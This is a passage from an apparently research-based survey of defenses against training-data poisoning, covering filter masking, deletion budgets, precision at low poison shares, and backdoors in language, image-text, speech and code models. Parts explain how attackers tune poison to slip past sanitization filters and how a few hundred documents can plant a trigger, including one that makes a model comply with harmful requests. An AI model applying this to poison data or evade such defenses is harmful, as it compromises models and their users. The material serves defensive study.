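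The choice of groups also makes the defenses look more effective than they are. The researchers tested TRIM and SEVER on the groups with the highest measured damage, and some of those groups will have ranked that high partly by chance, for instance because of an unfavorable training run. If the researchers had retrained the undefended model, the average damage in these groups would probably have fallen. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, accounts for an unknown part of the drop from 22 points to 9 or 10.

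The variation between the two sets of results cannot explain all of the reduction, because a fall from 48 points to −2 would mean about 17 or 18 fewer errors in a group of 35, which is much larger than that variation. TRIM also cut the damage by at least half in six of the 12 cells, and SEVER did so in five. These filters can evidently work against subpopulation attacks, but the tests are too small to establish how often they do.

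### What the study did not measure

The results for TRIM and SEVER don't include measurements of collateral damage to the rest of the population, so the trade between target damage and clean accuracy remains unmeasured for these two filters. TRIM's exact budget probably limited its collateral damage. With a group of 48, the average size for the five worst-hit groups of faces, TRIM would delete about 96 images at $\rho=2$. Even if all of them were clean, that would be 1.4% of the clean training set, compared with the 25% that activation clustering removed.

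A defender who had to guess the number of poisoned points might delete far more data. Knowing the exact number also removes one of the main difficulties of filtering, so TRIM and SEVER would probably do worse in practice than their good results here suggest.

Two control experiments would have made the results easier to interpret. One was to delete the same number of images at random and retrain the model. For activation clustering, this would have shown whether the 3.8 points of collateral damage came from losing a quarter of the data or from which images the filter removed. The other was to run each filter on unpoisoned data to isolate the filter's own effect.

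The study also does not test the filters on CIFAR-10 or the income data. The subpopulation attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues first tested spectral signatures on the same dataset, so testing that filter there would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of these tests. Slides from a 2021 university course taught by Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the study, summarize its findings: "No defense consistently decreases target damage without increasing collateral." This is clearly true of activation clustering on faces, but the published results for TRIM and SEVER omit collateral damage, so they support only the first half of the claim.

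The slides list two other defenses that the researchers evaluated, a certified defense and *fine-pruning*. Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean inputs and then continues training on separate clean data, so unlike the five filters, it requires trusted data. The slides include both defenses in their overall conclusion but give no figures for either.

Follow-up studies have focused on why some groups and models are easier to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found that vulnerability still differed widely between groups in the income data when the attacker used stronger methods than label flipping. According to *Fragile Giants*, the earlier study used linear models and found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability. A defender therefore cannot identify the groups at risk just by finding the smallest ones.

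*Fragile Giants* reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text and finds that larger models are considerably more vulnerable, which agrees with the differences between small and large models in the original study. The results for TRIM and SEVER on the small face model are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with larger networks.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) is the closest recent test of filters, but it examined FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. As in a subpopulation attack with flipped labels, every poison image is a genuine, unaltered image, but the attacker still needs a trigger at test time.

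FLIP changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. Without a defense, the model's clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, and it classified 99.7% of the triggered truck images as deer. Filtering the training data with SPECTRE and retraining the model cut attack success to about 1% and brought clean accuracy back up to 90.9%.

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, or about 10,000 images, when only 1,500 had wrong labels. At least 85% of the deleted images were therefore clean. Another method compared each image with the average representation of every class in a network trained without the labels. It deleted only 6% of the data and achieved higher clean accuracy and lower attack success. SPECTRE therefore deleted more clean images than it needed to, even though overall accuracy improved.

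The method that needs less computation worked less well on classes that look alike. On three harder pairs, including dogs and cats, it failed to stop about a quarter of the attack. Dey and Islam chose these pairs because their ambiguous images made wrong labels easiest to hide. Subpopulation attacks have a similar advantage when the targeted group lies near the boundary between two classes.

Here too, finding poison more reliably did not always make the retrained model safer. On two of the four pairs of classes, an existing method called Confident Learning ranked the poison above clean images more reliably than the method that needs less compute. But when the researchers retrained the model for the dog-and-cat attack, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often with Confident Learning as with the other method. Beyond a certain point, catching more poison no longer reduced attack success.

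## When the poison shapes the model that scores it

TRIM, ITLM and SEVER all score examples with a model trained on the suspect data, which exposes them to masking. Once the poison has changed that model enough, the filter deletes genuine examples, and the next model fits the poison more closely than the last one.

### Three groups of 20 points

Jagielski and colleagues built a small synthetic example of this failure. The clean data consists of three groups of 20 points with binary labels, and the attacker adds 30 mislabeled points to the second group. A logistic regression trained on all 90 points leans toward the attacker's label for that group. TRIM then removes the group's clean points instead of the poisoned ones, and the retrained model leans even further toward the false label. The researchers report similar results for SEVER.

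Poison makes up a third of this data set, compared with about 1% in the face experiments. But within the attacked group, the ratio of poison to clean points is 1.5, which is inside the range of 0.5 to 2 that the researchers used on faces.

The version of TRIM in this study starts from a model fitted to all the data, while the original regression version starts from one fitted to a random subset. A random start offers little protection, because a random subset contains, on average, the same proportion of poison as the full dataset.

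### How the ranking turns over

To see when this happens, suppose a group has 20 genuine members labeled 0, and the attacker adds copies of them labeled 1. The model can treat the group separately, so the probability it gives to label 1 is the share of the group's training points with that label. The loss on an example is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The model fits examples outside the group well, with a loss of 0.05 on each.

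| | 10 poison points | 30 poison points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the false label | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Loss on each poison point | **1.10** | 0.51 |
| Loss on each genuine member | 0.41 | **0.92** |

TRIM deletes all the poison and nothing else when there are 10 poison points and its deletion budget is 10. With 30 poison points and a budget of 30, it deletes the 20 genuine members first and then 10 of the poison points.

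In the second round, the model trains only on poison in this group and gives the false label a probability of, say, 0.99. The loss on a poison point falls to 0.01, and the loss on a genuine member rises to 4.6. TRIM therefore restores the 10 poison points it had deleted and deletes 10 clean examples from other groups instead. Its recall drops from 33% to zero. Further rounds cannot bring the genuine members back, because the model that scores them no longer trains on any of them.

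When a poisoned example and a genuine one have the same features but opposite labels, the poisoned one has the higher loss until the model gives the false label a probability above one half. Beyond that point, the genuine example has the higher loss and the model misclassifies it. A loss filter can therefore pick out the poisoned example only where the attack has not yet succeeded.

Gradient scores reverse at the same point. With 20 genuine members and 30 poison points, the model gives the false label a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier SEVER example. A genuine member's gradient is then 0.6 times its features, and a poison point's is −0.4 times its features. The totals are $20\times0.6=12$ and $30\times(-0.4)=-12$. They must cancel once training has finished, so the side with fewer examples has the longer gradients. If SEVER's direction $v$ lies along the group's features, which we can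 take to have length 1, each genuine member scores $0.6^2=0.36$ and each poison point $0.4^2=0.16$, so SEVER ranks the genuine members as more suspicious. With 10 poison points, each genuine member scores 0.11 and each poison point 0.44, and SEVER picks out the poison.

Scoring each class separately, as Diakonikolas and colleagues did for classification, should make the failure less severe. The poison and the genuine members have different labels, so SEVER would delete some of each.

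Real models share parameters across all groups in the data set, so thousands of other examples can keep a group's prediction from changing even when poison outnumbers the group's genuine members. When a group is already difficult for the clean model, much less poison may be enough to change the prediction.

Real groups also contain variety, which makes some of the poison easier for a filter to detect at first. In the face experiments, TRIM completely reversed the 48 points of damage that the attack had caused in one group. The poisoned model still classified about half of that group's test images correctly, so some of the poison probably still had a high loss. Deleting it would have improved the next model, which could then have helped the filter find more.

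### Filters that did worse than no filter

Masking can also occur without an attack on a small group. Diakonikolas and colleagues produced it in ridge regression with poison that drives all the model's weights to zero, so it predicts zero for every input. They used the drug data and a synthetic set of 5,000 training examples with 500 features.

SEVER was compared with four simpler filters, which respectively removed the examples with the most unusual inputs, the largest losses, the longest gradients and the gradients furthest from the average. The comparison also included RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and keeps the best one. Each filter ran for four rounds and deleted about half as many examples per round as there were poison points, so it could delete about twice as many examples in total as there were poison points.

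Most of these methods did worse than no defense because they removed mostly clean points. With 10% poison, the poison points' scores fell in the middle of the clean points' range, so a simple filter could not have removed them without deleting much of the clean data. Under SEVER, the same kind of poison had scores far out in the tail.

Loss fails here because, when a model predicts zero for everything, each example's residual is its recorded value. The attacker can keep the poison points' losses ordinary by giving them ordinary values. Among the clean examples, those with the largest recorded values have the largest losses, so a loss filter deletes them. These are also the examples that would do the most to move the poisoned model's weights away from zero.

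The researchers tuned the attack to defeat the simpler filters, so the result does not show how those filters perform against an attacker who ignores them. SEVER was also tested against attacks tuned to defeat it, and its error stayed fairly low.

### Poison designed to fit the model

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested how far an attacker can take this. They attacked linear classifiers protected by five common filters, which scored examples by:

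- distance from the average of their class;
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- distance from the low-dimensional space in which most of the data lies;
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbor.

Each filter deleted 5% of each class. The attacker added poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, so a filter that ranked points perfectly would have removed all the poison if it was spread evenly over the classes. The researchers ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that did best.

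| Data set | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison and the best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (images) | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

An attacker can make poison points harder to filter out by placing them close together. A point with several near-copies has close neighbors, so it looks normal to a filter that measures distance to neighbors. Training is also more likely to fit near-copies, since fitting one fits them all, and this lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the two-class linear models they studied and a fixed filter, an attacker can do just as much damage by concentrating all the poison at two points, one in each class.

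The other idea is to plan the masking. The attacker first finds a model that makes many errors on test data but still fits the training data fairly well. The attacker then chooses poison that has a low loss under this model and pulls the defender's model toward it. If the attack works, the defender's model ends up close to the planned one, and the loss filter does not flag the poison.

One of the attacks was weaker without the requirement that poison fit the planned model. Without it, the attack raised the Enron error only to 10.0% against the loss filter, compared with at least 23.7% against each of the five filters when the requirement was in place.

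The results depend heavily on the data. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that the two filters based on class averages are enough to rule out serious damage on the 1s and 7s when only a small share of the data is poisoned. Koh and colleagues suggest that the two text data sets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

These attackers also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of solving for the exact optimum, and again when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. These changes did not help the other four filters. To deliberately hide poison from a loss filter, an attacker therefore needs to predict the scoring model well.

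Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had no such forecast and only flipped labels. Koh and colleagues found label flipping much weaker than their own attacks when filters were in place, but they were trying to raise the error on the whole test set, which takes a large change to the model. An attacker who only wants to change the answer for 40 similar faces can do so by outnumbering them with mislabeled ones.

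The study underestimates the danger in one respect, because Koh and colleagues designed their attacks as if the filter would delete no clean points. They note that an attacker could instead place poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean data. TRIM removed such data on its own in the example with three groups.

### Poison hidden behind other poison

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on spam data with Koh and colleagues' attacks, and found a form of masking that more filtering could undo. The classifier was a *support vector machine*, whose loss is zero on any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. The gradient on such an example is also zero, so it gives SEVER no evidence that the example is poisoned.

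With 3% poison, some of the poison points were on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes after the first fit, and SEVER could detect them by their large gradients. Other poison points had moved the boundary so far that the model gave them the attacker's label, so their gradients were small. SEVER deleted the points it had detected and retrained the model. This moved the boundary and left some of the remaining poison points on the wrong side of it. Their gradients became large, so they could do more damage to the model, but SEVER could also detect them.

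The researchers examined 48 attacks at this poison share. After two rounds of filtering, the error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of them, but it was much higher in the other six and reached 13.5% in the worst case. When they ran SEVER on those six with three rounds instead of two, the error was at most 7.4%. They deleted fewer examples per round to make up for the extra round, so the improvement came from scoring the data again and not from deleting more examples.

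SEVER's advantage came from its better score as well as from repetition, because the rival loss filter also ran for two rounds. On synthetic data with 1.5% poison, the loss filter's error exceeded 30% in the attack that hurt it most. SEVER's error in the same attack was close to 5.8%, the error of a model trained on clean data, and it did not exceed 9.05% in any of the attacks.

This is good evidence that SEVER's score resists attacks that defeat a loss filter, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks designed to defeat SEVER. In the spam tests, the researchers picked the settings that hurt SEVER most, but the attack was designed to get past other filters. Koh and colleagues called for attacks on SEVER's method to test how robust it is.

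### Scoring before the model has learned the poison

A filter can also avoid masking by scoring the data early in training, as ITLM does by cutting its first rounds short. A study of language models shows how much this timing matters.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked models trained on a mixture of tasks to follow written instructions. They poisoned the training data so that a model would treat any text mentioning a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. With enough mislabeled examples, the model misclassified nearly all negative texts that contained the phrase, including in tasks they had not poisoned.

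Deleting the examples with the highest loss worked fairly well when the scores came from a model trained for two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison and had low loss on it. To remove half of the poison, the defender would then have had to delete 53.2% of the training set, compared with about 50% if deleting at random.

Wan and colleagues also scored the data with the model from before this training. That model had never seen the poison, so it could not have learned to give it a low loss, but removing half of the poison still meant deleting 22.4% of the data. A model that has not yet learned the tasks presumably has a high loss on many clean examples too. The best time to score the data is partway through training, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poison has no direct way to find it.

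Early scoring works only if the score separates poisoned images from clean ones. Some attacks alter images slightly rather than mislabel them, and these images may never produce a high loss. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested an outlier filter against such an attack on CIFAR-10. When the filter deleted 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random deletion. The random figure implies that 40% of the images being filtered were poisoned, and the filter would have lowered this share only to about 39%.

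*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tracked poison of this type through training. The effective poison points did not have the highest loss, and some lay well inside their class. Dropping high-loss examples during training removed more clean points than poison and left the effective poison in place.

### When more rounds or a better score can help

SEVER's results on spam partly support the objection that these failures come from crude scores or from stopping too early. Another round of filtering helps when the current model still exposes some of the poison and deleting it moves the next model back toward the clean data. Both conditions held in the six difficult spam attacks, and probably in the face group that TRIM repaired.

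In the invented group with 30 poison points, more rounds of filtering made things worse because each new model was trained on data that the previous model had already selected in favor of the poison. In both cases, the defender sees the filter delete poorly fitting examples and the training loss fall from round to round.

A better score helps when it measures something about the poison that masking doesn't hide. SEVER, which searches for a common direction in the gradients, did this in the regression tests, where the poison's losses looked ordinary but its combined push on the model did not. But in a group where poison outnumbers genuine members, the two push in opposite directions along the same line, and the genuine members have the longer gradients.

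*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* proposes EPIC, a method that relies on nearly the opposite property. A few passes into training, before the attack takes effect, the gradients of the effective poison points differ from those of other examples in their class and from one another. EPIC therefore uses clustering to find examples with isolated gradients and drops them as training proceeds. This should suit attacks that optimize each poison point separately. Poison that Koh and colleagues' attacker concentrates at two points would not look isolated, and neither would 80 mislabeled photographs of similar faces.

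A stronger penalty on large weights limits the influence of any single example, but it had mixed effects in Koh and colleagues' tests on spam. It sometimes made the loss filter more effective, because the model no longer matched the one the attacker had predicted. When the defender instead used the filter based on distance from the class average, a stronger penalty generally raised the error, because the model became less able to fit the clean data and the poison at the same time.

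The most direct way to avoid masking is to compute the score from data the attacker has not touched. Koh and colleagues describe two such defenses. One trains a model on a small trusted set, adds one suspect example, and rejects it if the model changes too much. The other measures each example's distance only to its neighbors in the trusted set, so poison points can no longer make one another look normal by being close together.

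Trusted data is expensive, and a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without also rejecting clean examples that don't resemble anything in it. In the earlier example, 2% of the clean photographs show white vans, so a trusted set of 500 drawn at random from them would contain about ten.

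## How many examples to remove

Filtering also depends on removing the right number of examples. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poison points. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger measured what happens when that number is wrong and proposed a way to estimate it.

### Wrong budgets for TRIM

The researchers used Jagielski and colleagues' three data sets, which cover warfarin doses, loans and house prices. Their attack, Flip, takes real examples with recorded values near one end of the allowed range and moves those values to the other end. They added 4% poison and ran TRIM six times, assuming poison shares of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%. They then trained seven kinds of regression model on the data TRIM kept.

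With TRIM, the average test error was lowest when the guessed number of poisoned points was correct. Lower guesses raised the error by leaving poison in the training data, and higher guesses raised it by removing clean points. TRIM removes the points that the model fits worst, so too high a guess leaves training data that looks more regular than the data the model will later be used on.

Developers usually choose a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. That doesn't work for the number of examples to remove, because the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data and contains poison too.

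Müller and colleagues instead use the training loss. Their method, iTrim, has three steps:

1. Pick a maximum plausible poison share and a series of evenly spaced guesses up to it.
2. Run TRIM with each guess and record the model's loss on the points it keeps.
3. Choose the first guess at which the loss has fallen by less than a threshold $t$ since the previous guess.

Deleting more examples lowers the loss a great deal while poison remains in the data, but only slightly once the poison is gone. The curve of loss against the guessed poison share therefore has a kink at the true share. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss dropped by several orders of magnitude by the time the guess reached 4%, then hardly changed. With all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well, and the researchers chose 0.001.

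As published, the rule tends to delete slightly too many examples, because it can stop only after a small fall, which comes one step after the kink. With guesses of 0, 2, 4 and 6% and a true share of 4%, it chooses 6%. On data without any poison, it chooses the first guess above zero.

The main test covered 26 data sets, the seven models and poison shares of up to 10%. To imitate a cautious defender, the researchers set TRIM's assumed poison share to 14% and let iTrim search up to 14%. iTrim had the lower average error throughout, by a wider margin when the true share was far below 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of the seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51.

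The kink is easy to see because Flip creates very large residuals. The kink would be less help in the earlier example of 1,000 people, in which TRIM deletes the 50 genuine members of a group and keeps 50 fakes. The loss would again fall quickly until TRIM had deleted 50 examples, and more slowly after that, so iTrim could find the right number and still delete the wrong people. When poison has ordinary residuals, as in the ridge regression attack on SEVER's rivals, there may be no kink.

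### How precision depends on the poison share

In the face experiments, precision was low largely because the poison was so rare. To calculate this effect in general, suppose a data set has $N$ examples and a poison share of $\varepsilon$, and a filter has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. It removes $r\varepsilon N$ poison points and $f(1-\varepsilon)N$ clean ones, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon+f(1-\varepsilon)}$$

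The following table applies this to a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, on a data set of one million examples.

| Poison share | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | Precision | Clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1% |

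The filter detects poison equally well in every row, but at a poison share of 0.01% it deletes 111 clean examples for each poisoned one it deletes. To raise precision to one half, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.009%, or about 90 clean examples in a million.

Low precision is a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect the deleted examples by hand or accuse the people who contributed them. For training, the last column matters more. The filter removes 1% of the clean data whether the precision is 91% or 0.9%, and losing a random 1% would hardly affect most models. Low precision therefore harms the model only if the lost examples matter. In a set of a million, though, 1% is about 10,000 examples, enough to include every member of a small group.

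The same reasoning applies to activation clustering on the face data. Even with a precision of about 2%, it would have done little harm if it had deleted 1% of the images instead of 25.7%.

### Poison counts that stay constant as data grows

Even the lowest poison shares in the table are high by the standards of large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the standard setup, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models trained on more text.

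The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no successful attack with 100.

The next table shows the effect on a filter. Its last two rows use the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate as before, counted in tokens.

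| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in the 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poison share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Clean tokens deleted | 120 million | 2.6 billion |
| Precision | 0.3% | 0.015% |

If an attacker needs $k$ documents regardless of the data set's size $N$, then the poison share is $\varepsilon=k/N$. When the data set is ten times as large, the poison share falls to a tenth, and at such low shares the filter's precision also falls to about a tenth. The filter still removes 1% of the clean data, so the amount of clean data lost grows with the data set while the amount of poison removed stays the same.

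Recall has to be high as well. A filter that removes 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker who expects a filter with 90% recall can add 2,500 documents, and 250 will remain. Those 2,500 documents would still make up only 0.0016% of the largest model's training data.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that a filter recognizes rare poison as well as common poison. The theorem for spectral signatures requires poison and clean examples to be about $24\sigma$ apart when 1% of a class is poison, and about $245\sigma$ apart when 0.01% is.

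Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training.

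The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can depend on the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer Michael, and nobody else, in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run's highest success rate was 42–62% with up to 400,000 clean examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the effect once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. An attacker apparently needs more than the minimum number of poisoned examples for the effect to withstand added clean data.

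A constant count is also less plausible for attacks without a trigger. A made-up trigger phrase rarely appears in clean text, so adding clean data does not contradict what the model learned about it. When an attack targets a natural group instead, more data from the same source includes more correctly labeled members of that group. The face data had about 40 members of the worst-hit group among 7,000 photographs. A set a hundred times as large would have about 4,000, and an attacker would need as many poison points to match them one for one. The poison share would stay near 0.6%, unless the attacker chose a smaller group.

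*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes this kind of triggerless attack, using comments in public discussions that favor one entity over another. A 65-million-parameter model trained on clean data preferred the favored entity 55.3% of the time. This rose gradually to 58.3%, 64.8% and 73.9% when 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. At the highest share, training the model to follow instructions removed more than half of the effect.

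### TraceGuard and its adaptive budget

Some newer filters try to infer the budget from the data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for collections of images paired with text. Its filter runs before training and uses CLIP, an existing pair of networks that give matching images and texts similar representations.

TraceGuard computes six features for each image-text pair. Some test whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts. Others measure how often a phrase recurs in the data, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image better. The filter builds five rankings from these features, then counts how many of them, from 0 to 5, place a pair among the most suspicious 10%.

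The filter then picks one ranking and considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%. For each share $p$, it computes the contrast $c$, which is the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average outside it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of

$$p\,(c-2)$$

Suppose the contrast is 3.9 for the top 5%, 3.0 for the top 10% and 1.9 for the top 20%. The formula gives 0.095, 0.100 and −0.02, so the filter would select the top 10%. It can still replace this set with another, such as all the examples that contain an uncommon phrase found in many of the suspicious examples.

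Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After training on the remaining data, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of at most 1%. Of the earlier filters compared, the one that removed the most poison on average removed 46.9% of it, along with 23.0% of the clean data.

For five attacks, Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with a perfect filter, which was given labels identifying the poisoned examples. In each case, both filters removed all the poison and the same total number of examples. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for success and accuracy come from single training runs.

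| Attack | Clean data removed | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Clean accuracy, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 5.3 | 31.1 → 0.9 | 43.1 → 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 0.0 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 81.6 → 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | 4.7 | 91.4 → 3.2 | 98.2 → 95.8 | 95.6 |
| MP-Nav | 4.5 | 94.3 → 0.7 | 88.3 → 74.2 | 71.2 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 10.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 59.7 | 60.9 |

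Deleting 4.5% of the clean data probably explains little of the 14-point loss on MP-Nav. The perfect filter lost even more, and a weaker version of TraceGuard that deleted as many examples but left the attack with an 80.5% success rate lost only 3 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from removing the poison, which must have helped the model on this test. The table does not measure collateral damage, because its "before" figures come from poisoned models instead of clean ones.

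TraceGuard deleted its largest share of clean data, 16.2%, when defending against an attack called BadMLLM. Clean performance for that attack meant the share of ordinary prompts to which the model gave any answer without the attacker's content, so a model could lose much useful knowledge without scoring worse.

The adaptive budget helped when there was a lot of poison. With 20% poison in the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard cut attack success to 4.0%, while a fixed budget of 5% left it at 97.6%. But TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested between 0 and 5%, which are still far above the rates at which Souly and colleagues' attacks succeeded.

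The filter also has to delete some examples. If no share passes the test, it starts from the smallest, 1%. On unpoisoned data, it deleted 5–10% of collections from a single source. Its five rankings share features, so an unusual but genuine example can rank high in several.

### Clustering spoken commands without labels

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) decide how many examples to remove based on how much the labels disagree. Their data set contains 85,511 one-second recordings with 12 labels, such as "left", "stop" and a catch-all class of other words. In the main attack, they added a faint clap to about 5,400 recordings from the catch-all class and labeled them "left".

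The filter first trains a network to learn representations of the recordings without using labels. It sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters and deletes each recording whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. A second round repeats the clustering with representations that separate the remaining labels better. A recording of another word with a faint clap and the label "left" still sounds like that word, so it tends to land among correctly labeled recordings, where its label is in the minority and the filter deletes it. The number of clusters indirectly controls how many recordings are removed, because fewer clusters mean more deletions of both poisoned and clean recordings.

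| Defense | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| Random deletion | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 85.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 91.4% |
| The same, deleting from one class only | 99.7% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 94.9% |
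| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.3% | 94.9% |

One-twelfth of the test recordings carry the trigger, so a successful attack lowers the figure in the accuracy column by about 8 points even if the model handles every ordinary recording correctly.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures did badly here, probably partly because there was so much poison. Both methods rely on poison being the minority in a class, but the class "left" had only 3,577 genuine recordings, so about 60% of the recordings labeled "left" were poison. If the recordings in this class formed two well-separated clusters, the smaller one would be the genuine one.

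Thebaud and colleagues also ran their filter on unpoisoned data, a control that most of the older studies lack. It deleted 5.45% of the recordings and lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, from 94.6% to 93.8%.

They then varied the words, the trigger sound and its volume. In all 11 attacks, the filter deleted less than 8% of the clean data, and in nine of them it removed more than 98% of the poison. The filter did worst when they raised the clap from 10% to 50% of its full volume. It caught 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. A loud clap probably dominates the representation, so recordings with the clap form their own clusters, in which "left" is the majority label.

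Deleting examples from only the most suspicious class kept nearly all the clean data, but it depended on the filter picking the right class. In an attack with only about 300 poisoned recordings, the filter picked the wrong class and removed none of the poisoned recordings.

### The poison that remains

A filter with high recall can still leave enough poison for an attack to work. When the trigger was music, the speech filter removed 98.6% of the poison, but about 75 poisoned recordings remained and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. When the trigger was a dog's bark, about 130 remained and the attack succeeded 22% of the time. In one of the image–text attacks, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%.

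*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The attacker inserts harmless code or renames variables in some functions, and gives each of those functions a description that says it loads safely from the disk. The researchers tested spectral signatures against nine such attacks, using 28 settings. The settings differed in how many directions of variation the score used, which network supplied the representations, and whether the filter deleted 10% or 15% of the data.

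Many attacks still worked under the usual setting from earlier studies. The table shows the five cases in which another setting reduced attack success. In the other four, including all three attacks with 1% poison, both settings reduced attack success to zero.

| Inserted code | Poison share | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
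| Always the same | 10% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Varied at random | 5% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Varied at random | 10% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The researchers identified the best settings by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. The best settings also depended on how much of the training data was poisoned. With 1% poison, attack success averaged 10.8% for settings that used ten or more directions and 97.8% for settings that used three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poison, settings with fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

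Deleting 15% of the training data instead of 10% reduced average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%. The BLEU score, which measures the quality of the descriptions from 0 to 100, fell from 18.4 to 18.2. With 1% poison, deleting either share removes at least nine clean functions for each poisoned one, but losing the clean functions did little measurable harm.

Le and colleagues also asked which simple measure best predicts whether an attack will survive. Across all settings, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defense's success. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a correlation of 0.76. For a fixed poison share and budget, the two measures rank settings identically, so the difference comes from comparing unequal shares and budgets. Precision barely predicted success at all. (The paper reports it as a "false positive rate", meaning the share of deleted examples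 that are clean.)

Even the share of clean data left after filtering can be a poor guide to how well a defense works. In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder, two settings each left about 0.04% poison in the data, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one and 50% with the other.

### Where the trade is mild

In several of these tests, filtering made the model much safer with very little loss of accuracy. The speech filter reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 0.3%, and its deletions lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by less than a point. The loss was small partly because the data contained many similar examples. Deleting 30% of the recordings at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

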